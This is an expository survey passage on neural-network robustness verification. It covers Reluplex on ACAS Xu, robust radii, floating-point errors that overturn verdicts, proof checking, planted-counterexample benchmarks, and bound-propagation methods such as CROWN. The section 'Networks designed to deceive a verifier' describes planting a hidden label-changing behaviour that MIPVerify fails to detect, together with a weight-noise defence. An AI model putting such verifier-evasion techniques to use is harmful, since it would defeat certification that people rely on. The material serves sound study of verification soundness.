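The formal queries for some properties are much narrower than their short descriptions. Property 6 covers intruders 12,000 to 62,000 feet away and at least 40° from straight ahead, but only if their heading is within 0.005 radians (0.3°) of one value, almost exactly opposite to the aircraft's own. The proof therefore doesn't cover distant intruders on parallel or crossing courses, although the short description sounds as though it includes every distant intruder. The proof also applies to only one network, the one used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no time is left before loss of vertical separation.

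Properties 5, 9 and 10 similarly restrict the heading to a range of 0.005 or 0.01 radians. These three and property 6 are the only single-network properties that Reluplex proved. It timed out on property 7, which allows every direction and heading. Five results are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Reluplex could not yet handle all five inputs varying widely at once.

A network can be pointwise robust at a point even if it labels that point wrongly. Property 5 specifies the correct advisory, "strong right", for a whole region defined in feet, radians and feet per second. Proving it also implies pointwise robustness at every point inside that region, at least as far as the nearest edge. Proving Property 3 does not, because that property rules out "clear of conflict" but allows the advisory to change from one turn to another.

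None of the ten properties shows that aircraft following the advisories will avoid each other, because that depends on how the aircraft move after each advisory. Katz and colleagues suggest combining Reluplex with an existing analysis of safe flight regions to prove that the aircraft will avoid each other.

### Robustness at five points

For pointwise robustness, Katz and colleagues used one of the 45 networks and five arbitrary input points. At each point they asked whether the advisory could change within an L∞ distance of δ, for five values of δ. Each entry gives the verdict and the time in seconds:

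| Point | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 609 | SAT, 24 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 135 |
| 2 | UNSAT, 5 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 5,880 |
| 3 | UNSAT, 1 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 863 |
| 4 | UNSAT, 7 | UNSAT, 656 | SAT, 1,168 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 2 |
| 5 | UNSAT, 6 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 14,560 |

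The network is robust at points 2, 3 and 5 for every δ tested, so the robust radius there is at least 0.1. At points 1 and 4 it is robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05, so both radii lie between those values. The 25 queries took a little over nine hours in total, including four hours for point 5 at δ = 0.1.

The paper does not state the units of δ. In raw units, 0.1 would mean 3 cm of distance but nearly 6° of angle, so δ is presumably measured on inputs rescaled to a common range.

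The best advisory changes at some distance or angle, so even a correct network should have a small radius at inputs close to that boundary. Katz and colleagues therefore expect users to set an acceptable δ for each point separately. Five points on one network are far too few to estimate how often the network is robust.

### Why larger regions take longer

For the three points that stayed robust, the proof time rose with every increase in δ. At point 5, a tenfold increase in δ made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. A larger δ leaves more ReLUs undecided, and each of them can double the number of cases to check.

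The SAT times, by contrast, varied irregularly with δ. At point 4 they fell from 1,168 seconds to 2 as δ doubled, while at point 1 they rose from 24 to 239 and then fell to 135. A larger box gives the solver more to search but may also contain more adversarial examples, and the solver can stop at the first one it finds.

Proofs also seem to take longer when δ is close to the robust radius. At δ = 0.025, points 1 and 4 took more than 600 seconds each, while the other three, which have larger radii, took between 53 and 221. A plausible reason is that, near the radius, another advisory can score almost as well as the original. Slightly loose bounds on the scores then cannot rule out a change of label, so the solver has to split further. A binary search for the exact radius runs into this difficulty repeatedly because its queries converge on the radius.

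### Limits on the scores

A follow-up paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), proposed a requirement better suited to inputs near a boundary. A network is *(δ, ε)-locally robust* at a point if no score changes by ε or more when the input moves by less than δ. Checking this takes only one copy of the network, unlike checking global robustness. At the time, Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

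The researchers consider this definition better than comparing labels, though it tests a different property. A "yes" guarantees the same advisory only if the best score leads by at least 2ε, and a "no" may reflect a score change that does not affect the advisory.

They tested five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network with δ fixed at 0.018. Each entry shows whether the network met the requirement, followed by the time in seconds on one machine and on five:

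| Point | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, 5 / 5 | No, 7,548 / 785 | Yes, 38,161 / 9,145 |
| 2 | Yes, 1,272 / 277 | Yes, 989 / 248 | Yes, 747 / 191 |
| 3 | Yes, 460 / 103 | Yes, 480 / 134 | Yes, 400 / 93 |
| 4 | No, 17 / 17 | Yes, 774 / 249 | Yes, 512 / 132 |
| 5 | Yes, 1,479 / 333 | Yes, 1,115 / 259 | Yes, 934 / 230 |

Point 1 again shows how hard queries near a threshold can be. Its largest score change lies between 0.02 and 0.03, and proving the 0.03 bound took more than ten hours on one machine, even though the much faster queries used a box of the same size.

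Using five machines instead of one usually made the proofs three to five times faster, because the condition "some score changes by ε or more" splits into separate queries that can run at the same time. For point 1 at ε = 0.02, the speed-up was 9.6 times, more than the number of machines. This can happen when a violation exists, because a single machine may have to finish several slow proofs before it reaches the query with the violation, while parallel machines can all stop as soon as one finds it.

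### Measuring an attack against the exact distance

Because Reluplex is complete, it can also show how close an attack comes to the best possible result. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had broken defensive distillation. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls their method the "ground truth attack" and describes it as the first serious attempt to calculate a classifier's exact robustness.

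The network had to be small. It classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy, using three hidden layers of 24 nodes and about 20,000 weights. The researchers targeted each of the nine wrong labels for ten test images, which gave 90 searches per network and norm. Each was a binary search like the one described earlier, but for a single wrong label. It started with limits of 0 and the distance to the adversarial example the attack found, and stopped when the limits were less than 0.001 apart.

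This takes about six queries from a typical starting distance of 0.042 in the L∞ norm. The result is the shortest distance to one particular wrong label. An image's robust radius is the smallest of its nine distances, so the averages below are higher than the average robust radius.

On the ordinary network, only 38 of the 90 L∞ searches finished. In those 38, the average distance was 0.042 for the attack's examples and 0.038 for the closest possible ones. The average improvement over the attack was 11.6%. The searches that finished were probably the easier ones, because the attack's average distance over all 90 was higher, at 0.063.

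Carlini and colleagues conclude that the attack is close to optimal and that this supports Madry and colleagues' hypothesis that gradient-based attacks find examples about as good as any other practical attack would. Although the attack did well on average, in many cases the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one it found. The attack follows the network's gradient downhill, and in the worst cases its first steps led away from the nearest example and towards a more distant one. When the researchers moved the starting point slightly towards the nearest example, the attack found it. An attacker could not do this without already knowing where that example was, and random changes to the starting point did not help much.

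With the L1 norm, only 6 of 90 searches finished on the ordinary network. The larger starting distances were one reason, since a search that starts at 7.55 needs 13 queries. The encoding was another. The researchers wrote each absolute value as

$$|d| = \mathrm{ReLU}(2d) - d,$$

which added 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, to a network that had only 72. As explained earlier, linear constraints with one extra unknown per pixel can describe the same region without any ReLUs. The poor L1 result therefore says little about how hard L1 robustness is to verify.

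### Did adversarial training work?

*Adversarial training* means training a network on adversarial examples generated during training. Attacks alone are a poor test of its effect because a network may learn to resist mainly the attack it trained on, as LeNet did in Bastani and colleagues' experiments. Exact distances don't depend on any attack, so they avoid this problem.

Carlini and colleagues trained a second copy of their digit network with the method of Madry and colleagues, which trains on examples generated by a strong, multi-step attack. Across the 35 L∞ searches that finished on both networks, the average distance to the closest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper reports this ratio as a 423% improvement, but the increase is 323%.) The distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack were about 12% above the minimum on both networks, so there was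 no sign that training had only made adversarial examples harder to find.

In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the closest adversarial example was nearer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. Robustness can therefore improve on average while some individual inputs become less robust. No future attack can find an adversarial example closer than the proven distances, but these distances apply only to the images, target labels and networks tested. They do not prove that the same training helps a large network, although Carlini and colleagues argue that success on a small network gives users more confidence in the training.

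The adversarially trained network was also much easier to verify. Reluplex finished 81 of its 90 L∞ searches, compared with 38 on the ordinary network, and 64 of its 90 L1 searches, compared with 6. The researchers had expected the opposite, because its adversarial examples were further away and the searches had to cover larger regions. They suspected that the network relied less on its ReLUs switching state, but when they counted how many switched between each original image and its adversarial example, they found no significant difference between the two networks. The explanation may still be partly right, because the count covers only two points, while the difficulty of a proof depends on how many ReLUs could switch anywhere in the region.

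## Can a verdict of robust be wrong?

A verdict of robust can be wrong. The soundness proof for Reluplex covers the algorithm's rules, but the program that implements them may contain bugs, and it rounds its numbers. Even a correct verdict describes an ideal network with unlimited precision, and the deployed network may give a different label. Researchers have found wrong "robust" verdicts from each of these causes.

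### Rounding errors in Reluplex

Katz and colleagues implemented Reluplex with double-precision numbers, which hold about 16 significant decimal digits. Every pivot multiplies and divides coefficients in the tableau and rounds the results. A large network can need millions of pivots, so small errors can build up. Dividing by a number close to 0 magnifies these errors, so the implementation tries to avoid such pivots.

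It also measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots. The original tableau $T_0$ expresses each variable that was basic at the start in terms of the others. The program inserts the current values into those equations and adds up the discrepancies:

$$\sum_{i} \Big|\, \alpha(x_i) - \sum_{j} (T_0)_{i,j}\,\alpha(x_j) \Big|.$$

If the total error exceeds $10^{-6}$, the program recalculates the current tableau from $T_0$. This takes far fewer pivots than the search did, so it introduces less error. Most experiments needed two or fewer recalculations.

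Katz and colleagues state that the technique "does not guarantee soundness". As they describe it, the restoration corrects the coefficients but not the bounds the solver has already derived from them. A bound that rounding has made slightly too tight can exclude the only counterexample. In the two-input network at $\delta = 0.5$, class B can at best tie with class A, so the maximum of $B - A$ is exactly 0, and the correct verdict is SAT. An error that lowers this maximum to $-10^{-16}$ changes the verdict to UNSAT.

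Jia and Rinard (2020) note in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that other researchers had seen Reluplex occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks.

### How the order of addition can change a label

With rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Class A has the constant score 0.5, and the score of class B is the sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. The exact sum is 0.8, so the label should be B. The computer may get any of three results:

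- From left to right, $100 + 0.4 = 100.4$ rounds to 100. The second 0.4 disappears in the same way, and subtracting 100 leaves 0. The label is A.
- If 100 and −100 cancel first, the sum is 0.8 and the label is B.
- If the program adds the two small terms first, $100 + 0.8$ rounds to 101. Subtracting 100 leaves 1, and the label is again B.

Double precision keeps more digits but has the same problem. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$, which comes to 0 when computed from left to right and to 2020 if the two large numbers cancel first. One node in an image classifier may add hundreds of terms, and different software adds them in different orders.

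### Wrong verdicts near the threshold

Jia and Rinard tested whether such small errors can overturn verdicts about normally trained networks. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that writes the query as a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to Gurobi. Their two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, were adversarially trained. MIPVerify could prove robustness for 94.63% of the MNIST test images at an L∞ distance of 0.1, and for 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255.

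The researchers took 32 images with proven robustness from each collection and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then searched the perturbation region for an image that the running network would mislabel. They repeated this for five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Two run on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example even though MIPVerify had proved that none existed.

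The implementation that uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the other four but less accurate, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. The other four failed in 8 to 18 cases each.

These failure rates are weak evidence of how often a typical verdict is wrong, because the researchers chose images for which a tiny error could change the result. However, such images exist for practically every classifier. As an input moves from a point where the network is robust to a point with a different label, the lowest margin in the surrounding box changes continuously from positive to negative. Somewhere along the way, it is positive but smaller than the rounding error. Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would call the network robust there, but the running network could still mislabel an input in the box.

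Looser verifiers are partly protected from rounding errors, though not by design. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on relaxation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, all of which MIPVerify reported as robust. The relaxation makes CROWN's bounds so conservative that a rounding error is unlikely to matter on an ordinary network. This protection fails if an attacker can design the network, and Jia and Rinard built one for which CROWN's verdict was wrong.

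### Networks designed to deceive a verifier

A designer who wants the verifier to fail can cause much larger errors. Zombori and colleagues built small networks in which a rounding error inside the verifier's solver completely hides one of the two classes. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings, using MIPVerify with three solvers. Every time, the verifier reported that no adversarial example existed, although one did.

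They then added a hidden behaviour to an MNIST classifier, so that one particular small change to an image would always alter its label. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were misclassified or had an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.1, the same figure it had reported for the original classifier. The correct figure for the altered classifier was 100%.

This kind of deception matters most if an authority uses a verifier to certify networks from outside suppliers. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by a tiny fraction before verification. Changes of one part in a billion left the original classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and its adversarial error at 4.38%. The noise upsets the precise balance of numbers that the deception depends on, and in about half of all cases this permanently disables the hidden behaviour. In a case where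 the behaviour survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

The defence takes little computation, but the certificate then covers the altered network, not the one the supplier submitted. Zombori and colleagues also expect that other numerical attacks are possible, and this defence might not stop them.

### The network that actually runs

Even if the verifier uses exact arithmetic, its proof can be wrong about the network in use, because the program that runs the network still rounds its results. In the three-digit example, an exact verifier would correctly prove that B scores 0.8 and wins, but a program that adds from left to right would still answer A. The same weights may also produce different labels on two computers, so a test on one does not show what the other will do.

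Zombori and colleagues conclude that a reliable verifier must model the order of the operations as well as the number format. Its verdict would then hold only for implementations that use that order and format. Parallel hardware makes this harder, because the order of addition can change from one run to the next. The verdict would have to hold for every possible order, and the number of orders grows exponentially with the number of terms.

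### Safer arithmetic and its costs

The simplest precaution is to prove robustness for a slightly larger $\delta$ than the one claimed, for example proving it at $\delta = 0.1$ and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee, because the verifier's error can exceed that gap. A designer can also scale a network's scores to defeat any fixed safety margin. The results for CROWN suggest, however, that some slack helps with ordinary networks.

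*Outward rounding* guarantees that the true value always stays between the verifier's computed bounds, because the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In three-digit arithmetic, the sum $100 + 0.4$ lies between 100 and 101. Adding the second 0.4 widens the range to between 100 and 102, and subtracting 100 leaves a range from 0 to 2. A's score of 0.5 lies inside that range, so the verifier cannot determine which class wins and returns "unknown".

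Allowing for floating-point error may leave queries close to the robust radius unsettled, so the verifier is no longer strictly complete. Every calculation that contributes to the verdict must allow for this error, including the bounds computed before the verifier calls a solver. For the verdict to cover the running network as well, the bounds must also allow for how that network performs its arithmetic. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or to lower-precision hardware can invalidate the guarantee. Jia and Rinard therefore want developers to state which implementations their verdicts cover. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, say in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that it maintains floating-point soundness.

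Exact arithmetic eliminates rounding in the verifier, but Katz and colleagues did not use it because it is slower. Even then, the verdict is valid only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.

Another option is to change the network by *quantisation*, which restricts its weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. For example, if activations are multiples of 1/8 and weights are multiples of 1/4, then every product and every sum of products is a multiple of 1/32. As long as the implementation's error is below 1/64, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 1/32 recovers the exact value, regardless of the order of addition. The verifier and the running network then agree exactly. However, developers have to train the network in this form, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied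 robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

### Proofs that another program can check

A SAT verdict needs none of these precautions, because the user can check the counterexample by running it through the network in use. Kaulen and colleagues relied on this check in the 2025 verification competition. When tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample, which the organisers ran through the standard program onnxruntime. Some tools had listed network outputs that differed from onnxruntime's, so the organisers used only the inputs. If a counterexample fails this check, the query remains open, because another counterexample may exist.

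For UNSAT, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified Marabou to write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. Their method uses *Farkas' lemma*, a standard theorem about linear constraints. Suppose a linear problem consists of equations $A V = 0$ and a lower and upper bound on each variable in $V$. If the problem has no solution, the lemma guarantees that there is a list of multipliers $w$, one per equation, such that

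$$w^{\mathsf T} A V < 0 \quad \text{for every } V \text{ within the bounds.}$$

We can multiply the equations by these numbers and add them to get an equation whose left-hand side is always negative. But the original equations require it to be 0, so they cannot all hold. Finding these numbers requires running the simplex method, but we can check them using only multiplication and addition.

Isac and colleagues illustrate this with two ReLUs in a row:

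$$b_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad b_2 = -2f_1, \qquad y = f_2,$$

where $b$ and $f$ are the input and output of each ReLU, $x_1$ lies between 2 and 3, and $x_2$ lies between −1 and 1. The query asks whether $y$ can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The answer is UNSAT, because $b_1$ is at least 1, which makes $b_2$ at most −2 and $y$ equal to 0. Marabou's proof is a tree that follows its case splits, with a separate contradiction at the end of each branch:

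| Assumed states | Combined equation | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive, so $b_1 \le 0$ | $-x_1 + x_2 + b_1 = 0$ | The left side is at most $-2 + 1 + 0 = -1$ |
| First active, second inactive, so $f_2 = 0$ | None needed | $f_2 = y$ must be at least 0.25 |
| Both active, so $b_2 \ge 0$ | $-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 = 0$ | The left side is at most $-4 + 2 - 0 = -2$ |

The equation in the last row is the sum of $-b_2 - 2f_1 = 0$, −2 times $x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0$, and −2 times $b_1 - f_1 = 0$. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query, that every split covers both states of a ReLU, and that each branch ends in a contradiction. It never has to divide, so it is less prone to rounding errors than the verifier.

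Bound tightening could make these proofs very long, because Marabou may derive many thousands of bounds in one run. Isac and colleagues therefore store only two lists of multipliers per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound. Some bounds follow from the ReLU rather than from a linear equation. For example, if $f$ is at most 5, then $b$ is at most 5. The proof records each such step as a lemma, which the checker accepts only if it follows a rule on a fixed list.

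The researchers tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, of which 113 were UNSAT. Writing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query. But they had turned off the bound-tightening steps that could not yet produce proofs, so the increase may be larger than 5.7% when compared with Marabou with those steps turned on.

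The proofs contained more than 1.46 million branch endings, about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 of them, spread over 16 of the 113 queries. Isac and colleagues passed these 77 small problems to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic, and it confirmed that each was UNSAT within 20 seconds. Some of Marabou's proofs were therefore faulty, but the researchers found no wrong verdict. Running the fast verifier first and using an exact solver only on the parts the checker rejects avoids the slowness of using exact arithmetic throughout.

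Marabou simplifies the query before it starts recording proof steps, so checking the proof would not reveal an error in the simplification. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production works with only some of the verifier's features. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proofs can also use a lot of memory, because their size depends on the number of case splits.

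The checker is also a program and may have bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore presents a checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Imandra has verified the proof that the checker's central step is correct, meaning that if a list of multipliers passes the check, the corresponding linear query has no solution. The user still has to trust Imandra, but no longer has to trust the verifier's code, which is much larger and changes faster.

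### Planted counterexamples

Most verifiers do not produce proofs, and developers usually check them by comparing their verdicts. This comparison exposes a wrong verdict of robust only if some tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou returned a verdict of "proved" for every property in a set of queries about vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

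*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts this case and proposes a direct test. The test uses networks built to have known counterexamples, so a verdict of "robust" on any query with a known counterexample must be wrong. The counterexamples have to be hard to find because many verifiers run a quick attack first. If that attack succeeded, the verifier would report the violation without running the code under test.

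To plant a counterexample, the researchers picked a random point in the perturbation region, some distance from the original input, and assigned it a wrong label. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals. It had to misclassify the planted point by a small margin, because a large margin would make the point easier for attacks to find, and it had to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. New attacks in each round of training tended to undo earlier progress, so they kept training on the attacks from several recent rounds. Afterwards they ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted point it found.

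The resulting collection has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. It includes fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. It also contains queries without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume that "robust" is always the wrong answer. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of the researchers also develop α,β-CROWN.

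A wrong verdict on one of these queries proves that the verifier has a bug, but a verifier that passes may still have bugs that other networks would trigger. The version described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) has one simple feed-forward network and one *residual network*, in which some connections skip layers. Both use only standard operations that most verifiers support, so many tools can take part. However, this leaves out vision transformers, the type of network on which Marabou erred in 2023.

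## Which methods overtook Reluplex, and how large a network can be verified now?

The verifiers that overtook Reluplex still split a query by assuming a ReLU is active or inactive, but they need fewer splits because they compute tighter bounds on the network's outputs. They use mixed-integer programming, fast methods for bounding a whole network at once, and better strategies for choosing the next split. Several now settle every ACAS Xu query in less than two minutes, including those on which Reluplex timed out.

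### A binary variable for each ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. To encode a ReLU with input $b$ and output $f$, we need a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on $b$ over the perturbation region. If these bounds leave the state undecided, so that $l < 0 < u$, we add a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le u\,a, \qquad f \le b - l(1-a).$$

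If $a = 1$, the last constraint becomes $f \le b$, so $f = b$ and the ReLU is active. If $a = 0$, the third becomes $f \le 0$, so $f = 0$ and the ReLU is inactive. The encoding is exact. If the bounds fix a ReLU's state, that ReLU needs no binary variable.

Katz and colleagues had also tried the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, but with one very large constant in place of $l$ and $u$. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, calculated separate bounds for every ReLU. They used a fast method first and solved linear programs only for the ReLUs it left undecided. They reported that their tool, MIPVerify, found the nearest adversarial example two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

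The bounds matter because the solver begins by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on $f$ are then least restrictive where they cross, at $a = (b-l)/(u-l)$, which gives

$$f \le \frac{u\,(b-l)}{u-l}.$$

Together with $f \ge 0$ and $f \ge b$, this line encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle. pyNeVer uses the same *triangle relaxation*. Tighter bounds $l$ and $u$ make the triangle smaller.

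### Intervals

*Interval bound propagation* is the cheapest way to get $l$ and $u$. Suppose each value in a layer lies within a distance $r$ of a centre $c$, where $c$ and $r$ are lists with one entry per node. After a layer with weights $W$ and biases $B$, the new centres and distances are

$$c' = Wc + B, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then maps the two ends of each interval, $c' - r'$ and $c' + r'$, to their new positions. The whole calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

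The two-input network from the robust-radius example shows how much precision this loses. Its margin at the input $(0.5, 0)$ is $1 + h_2 - h_1$, and its robust radius there is 0.5. In the box of size δ, the inputs of both ReLUs, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, lie between $0.5 - 2\delta$ and $0.5 + 2\delta$. For δ up to 0.25, interval arithmetic combines the smallest $h_2$ with the largest $h_1$ and gets a margin of at least

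$$1 + (0.5 - 2\delta) - (0.5 + 2\delta) = 1 - 4\delta.$$

This reaches zero at $\delta = 0.25$, half the true radius. For larger boxes the smallest $h_2$ is 0 and the bound is $0.5 - 2\delta$, which is negative. The true minimum is $1 - 2\delta$. The bound is loose because it combines the largest $h_1$, which occurs when $x_1$ is at the top of its range, with the smallest $h_2$, which occurs when $x_1$ is at the bottom. Interval arithmetic does not track that both depend on the same $x_1$.

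### What the triangle can prove

A linear program keeps track of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so up to $\delta = 0.25$, where both ReLUs are certainly active, it finds the exact minimum. Beyond that point both are undecided and the triangle comes in, with $l = 0.5 - 2\delta$ and $u = 0.5 + 2\delta$. The lowest margin that the relaxed problem allows is the minimum of

$$1 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) - s\,(x_1 + x_2 - l), \qquad s = \frac{u}{u-l} = \frac{0.5 + 2\delta}{4\delta}.$$

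Raising $x_2$ never increases either of the two variable terms, so the minimum has $x_2 = \delta$. Raising $x_1$ lowers the margin until $x_1$ reaches δ. After that $h_2$ grows by 1 for every unit of $x_1$, while the limit on $h_1$ grows only by $s$, which is less than 1. The minimum is therefore at $(\delta, \delta)$, where it equals

$$1 - \frac{(0.5 + 2\delta)(4\delta - 0.5)}{4\delta}.$$

Setting this to zero gives $8\delta^2 - 3\delta - 0.25 = 0$, whose positive solution is $\delta = (3 + \sqrt{17})/16 \approx 0.445$, so the triangle relaxation proves robustness almost up to the true radius.

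At $\delta = 0.45$, the relaxation fails to prove robustness because the relaxed problem has a solution at $(0.45, 0.45)$ with $h_1 \approx 1.011$ and $h_2 = 0$, which gives a margin of about −0.011. The real network has $h_1 = 0.9$ and a margin of 0.1 at that point, so the counterexample is spurious.

### Linear bounds without a linear program

Solving linear programs for every node of a large network is slow. CROWN, the incomplete verifier whose loose bounds protected it from rounding errors in Jia and Rinard's tests, avoids linear programs. It keeps the upper edge of each triangle but replaces the two lower edges with a single line through the origin, $f \ge \alpha b$, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. Each ReLU then has one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound, which CROWN can substitute into the margin layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The result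 is one linear expression in the inputs. Its minimum over a box is easy to compute because each input takes the value at whichever end of its range lowers the expression.

For $\delta = 0.4$ the two-input network has $l = -0.3$, $u = 1.3$ and $s = 0.8125$. The margin contains $h_2$ with a plus sign and $h_1$ with a minus sign, so CROWN needs a lower line for $h_2$ and an upper line for $h_1$. With $\alpha = 1$ the substitution gives

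$$1 + (x_1 - x_2) - 0.8125\,(x_1 + x_2 + 0.3) = 0.75625 + 0.1875\,x_1 - 1.8125\,x_2.$$

The lowest value in the box is at $(0.1, 0.4)$ and equals 0.05. That proves robustness at 0.4 with a few multiplications.

CROWN chooses the slope by a fixed rule. The slope is 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. In this example the slope is 1, which gives a bound of $1.25 - 3\delta$, so the proof works for $\delta$ up to about 0.417. A slope of 0 would have given $0.5 - 2\delta$, which is no better than the interval bound.

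Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. At $\delta = 0.4$ the best slope is 0.8125, the same as $s$. The terms in $x_1$ then cancel, and the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.106, exactly what the triangle gives. The α in α,β-CROWN, the tool that has led recent verification competitions, refers to this search. According to its developers (in Kaulen and colleagues), the tool improves the slopes by gradient ascent and tightens the bounds of the intermediate layers at the same time. It runs on graphics processors, which are well suited to the matrix multiplications involved.

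### Branch and bound

None of these relaxations can prove robustness all the way to 0.5 by itself, so a verifier must also split the problem into cases. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel and colleagues treated Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, where a verifier can improve its bounds, its choice of splits, or both. When Reluplex computes bounds, it ignores how each undecided ReLU's output depends on its input, whereas the triangle relaxation keeps an approximate constraint between them.

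At $\delta = 0.45$, suppose the verifier splits on the first ReLU of the example:

- If it is active, $h_1$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ exactly. With the triangle still in place for $h_2$, the lowest margin is $1 - 2\delta = 0.1$.
- If it is inactive, $h_1$ is 0 and the margin is at least 1.

Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. The bound $1 - 2\delta$ is the true minimum, so one split on this ReLU proves robustness for every δ below 0.5.

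Splitting on the second ReLU instead would have left the bound at −0.011 in the half where that ReLU is active. The spurious counterexample at $(0.45, 0.45)$ lies on the boundary between the halves, so the split doesn't exclude it and the verifier would have to split again. The algorithm of Bunel and colleagues therefore calculates quick bounds for the possible halves before it splits and chooses the split with the tightest bounds, according to *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025). A mixed-integer solver follows the same general procedure. Its first relaxed solution at $\delta = 0.45$ has $a \approx 0.72$ for the first ReLU, which is neither 0 nor 1, so the solver tries both values.

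The table compares the lowest margin each method can guarantee around $(0.5, 0)$:

| Method | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.45 | Proves robustness below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.25 |
| CROWN with its fixed slope | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.417 |
| Triangle, or CROWN with the best slope | 0.6 | 0.106 | −0.011 | 0.445 |
| Triangle and one split on the first ReLU | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

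A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. If it cuts the range of $x_1$ at 0.5, intervals give a margin of at least $0.5 - \delta$ in the left half and $1 - 3\delta$ in the right half. This one cut lets plain intervals prove robustness for $\delta$ up to 0.333 instead of 0.25. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs. Halving all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network produces 32 boxes, but halving all 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph would produce $2^{3072}$. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

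### Using a split without a linear program

Splitting is a problem for fast bound propagation. Assuming, for example, that "the second ReLU is inactive" adds the constraint $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, which cuts the box diagonally. A linear program handles this constraint easily, but CROWN minimizes over the whole box, so its minimum may lie at a corner that the constraint excludes.

In that half at $\delta = 0.45$, $x_2 \ge x_1 \ge 0.05$, so $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0.1$. The first ReLU must therefore be active, and the margin is $1 - (x_1 + x_2)$. The minimum of this expression over the full box is −0.4, at the corner $(0.95, 0.45)$, but that corner is outside this half because $x_1 > x_2$ there.

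The β-CROWN method corrects this by adding a multiple of the constraint to the expression. For any $\beta \ge 0$, the term $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ is zero or negative throughout the half, so

$$\text{margin} \ge 1 - (x_1 + x_2) + \beta\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The lowest value over the box is −0.4 with $\beta = 0$ and −0.15 with $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 1$, the expression becomes $1 - 2x_2$ and its lowest value is 0.1, the exact minimum. Increasing β past 1 makes the bound worse. The verifier searches for a good β by gradient ascent and can stop at any time, because every non-negative β gives a valid bound.

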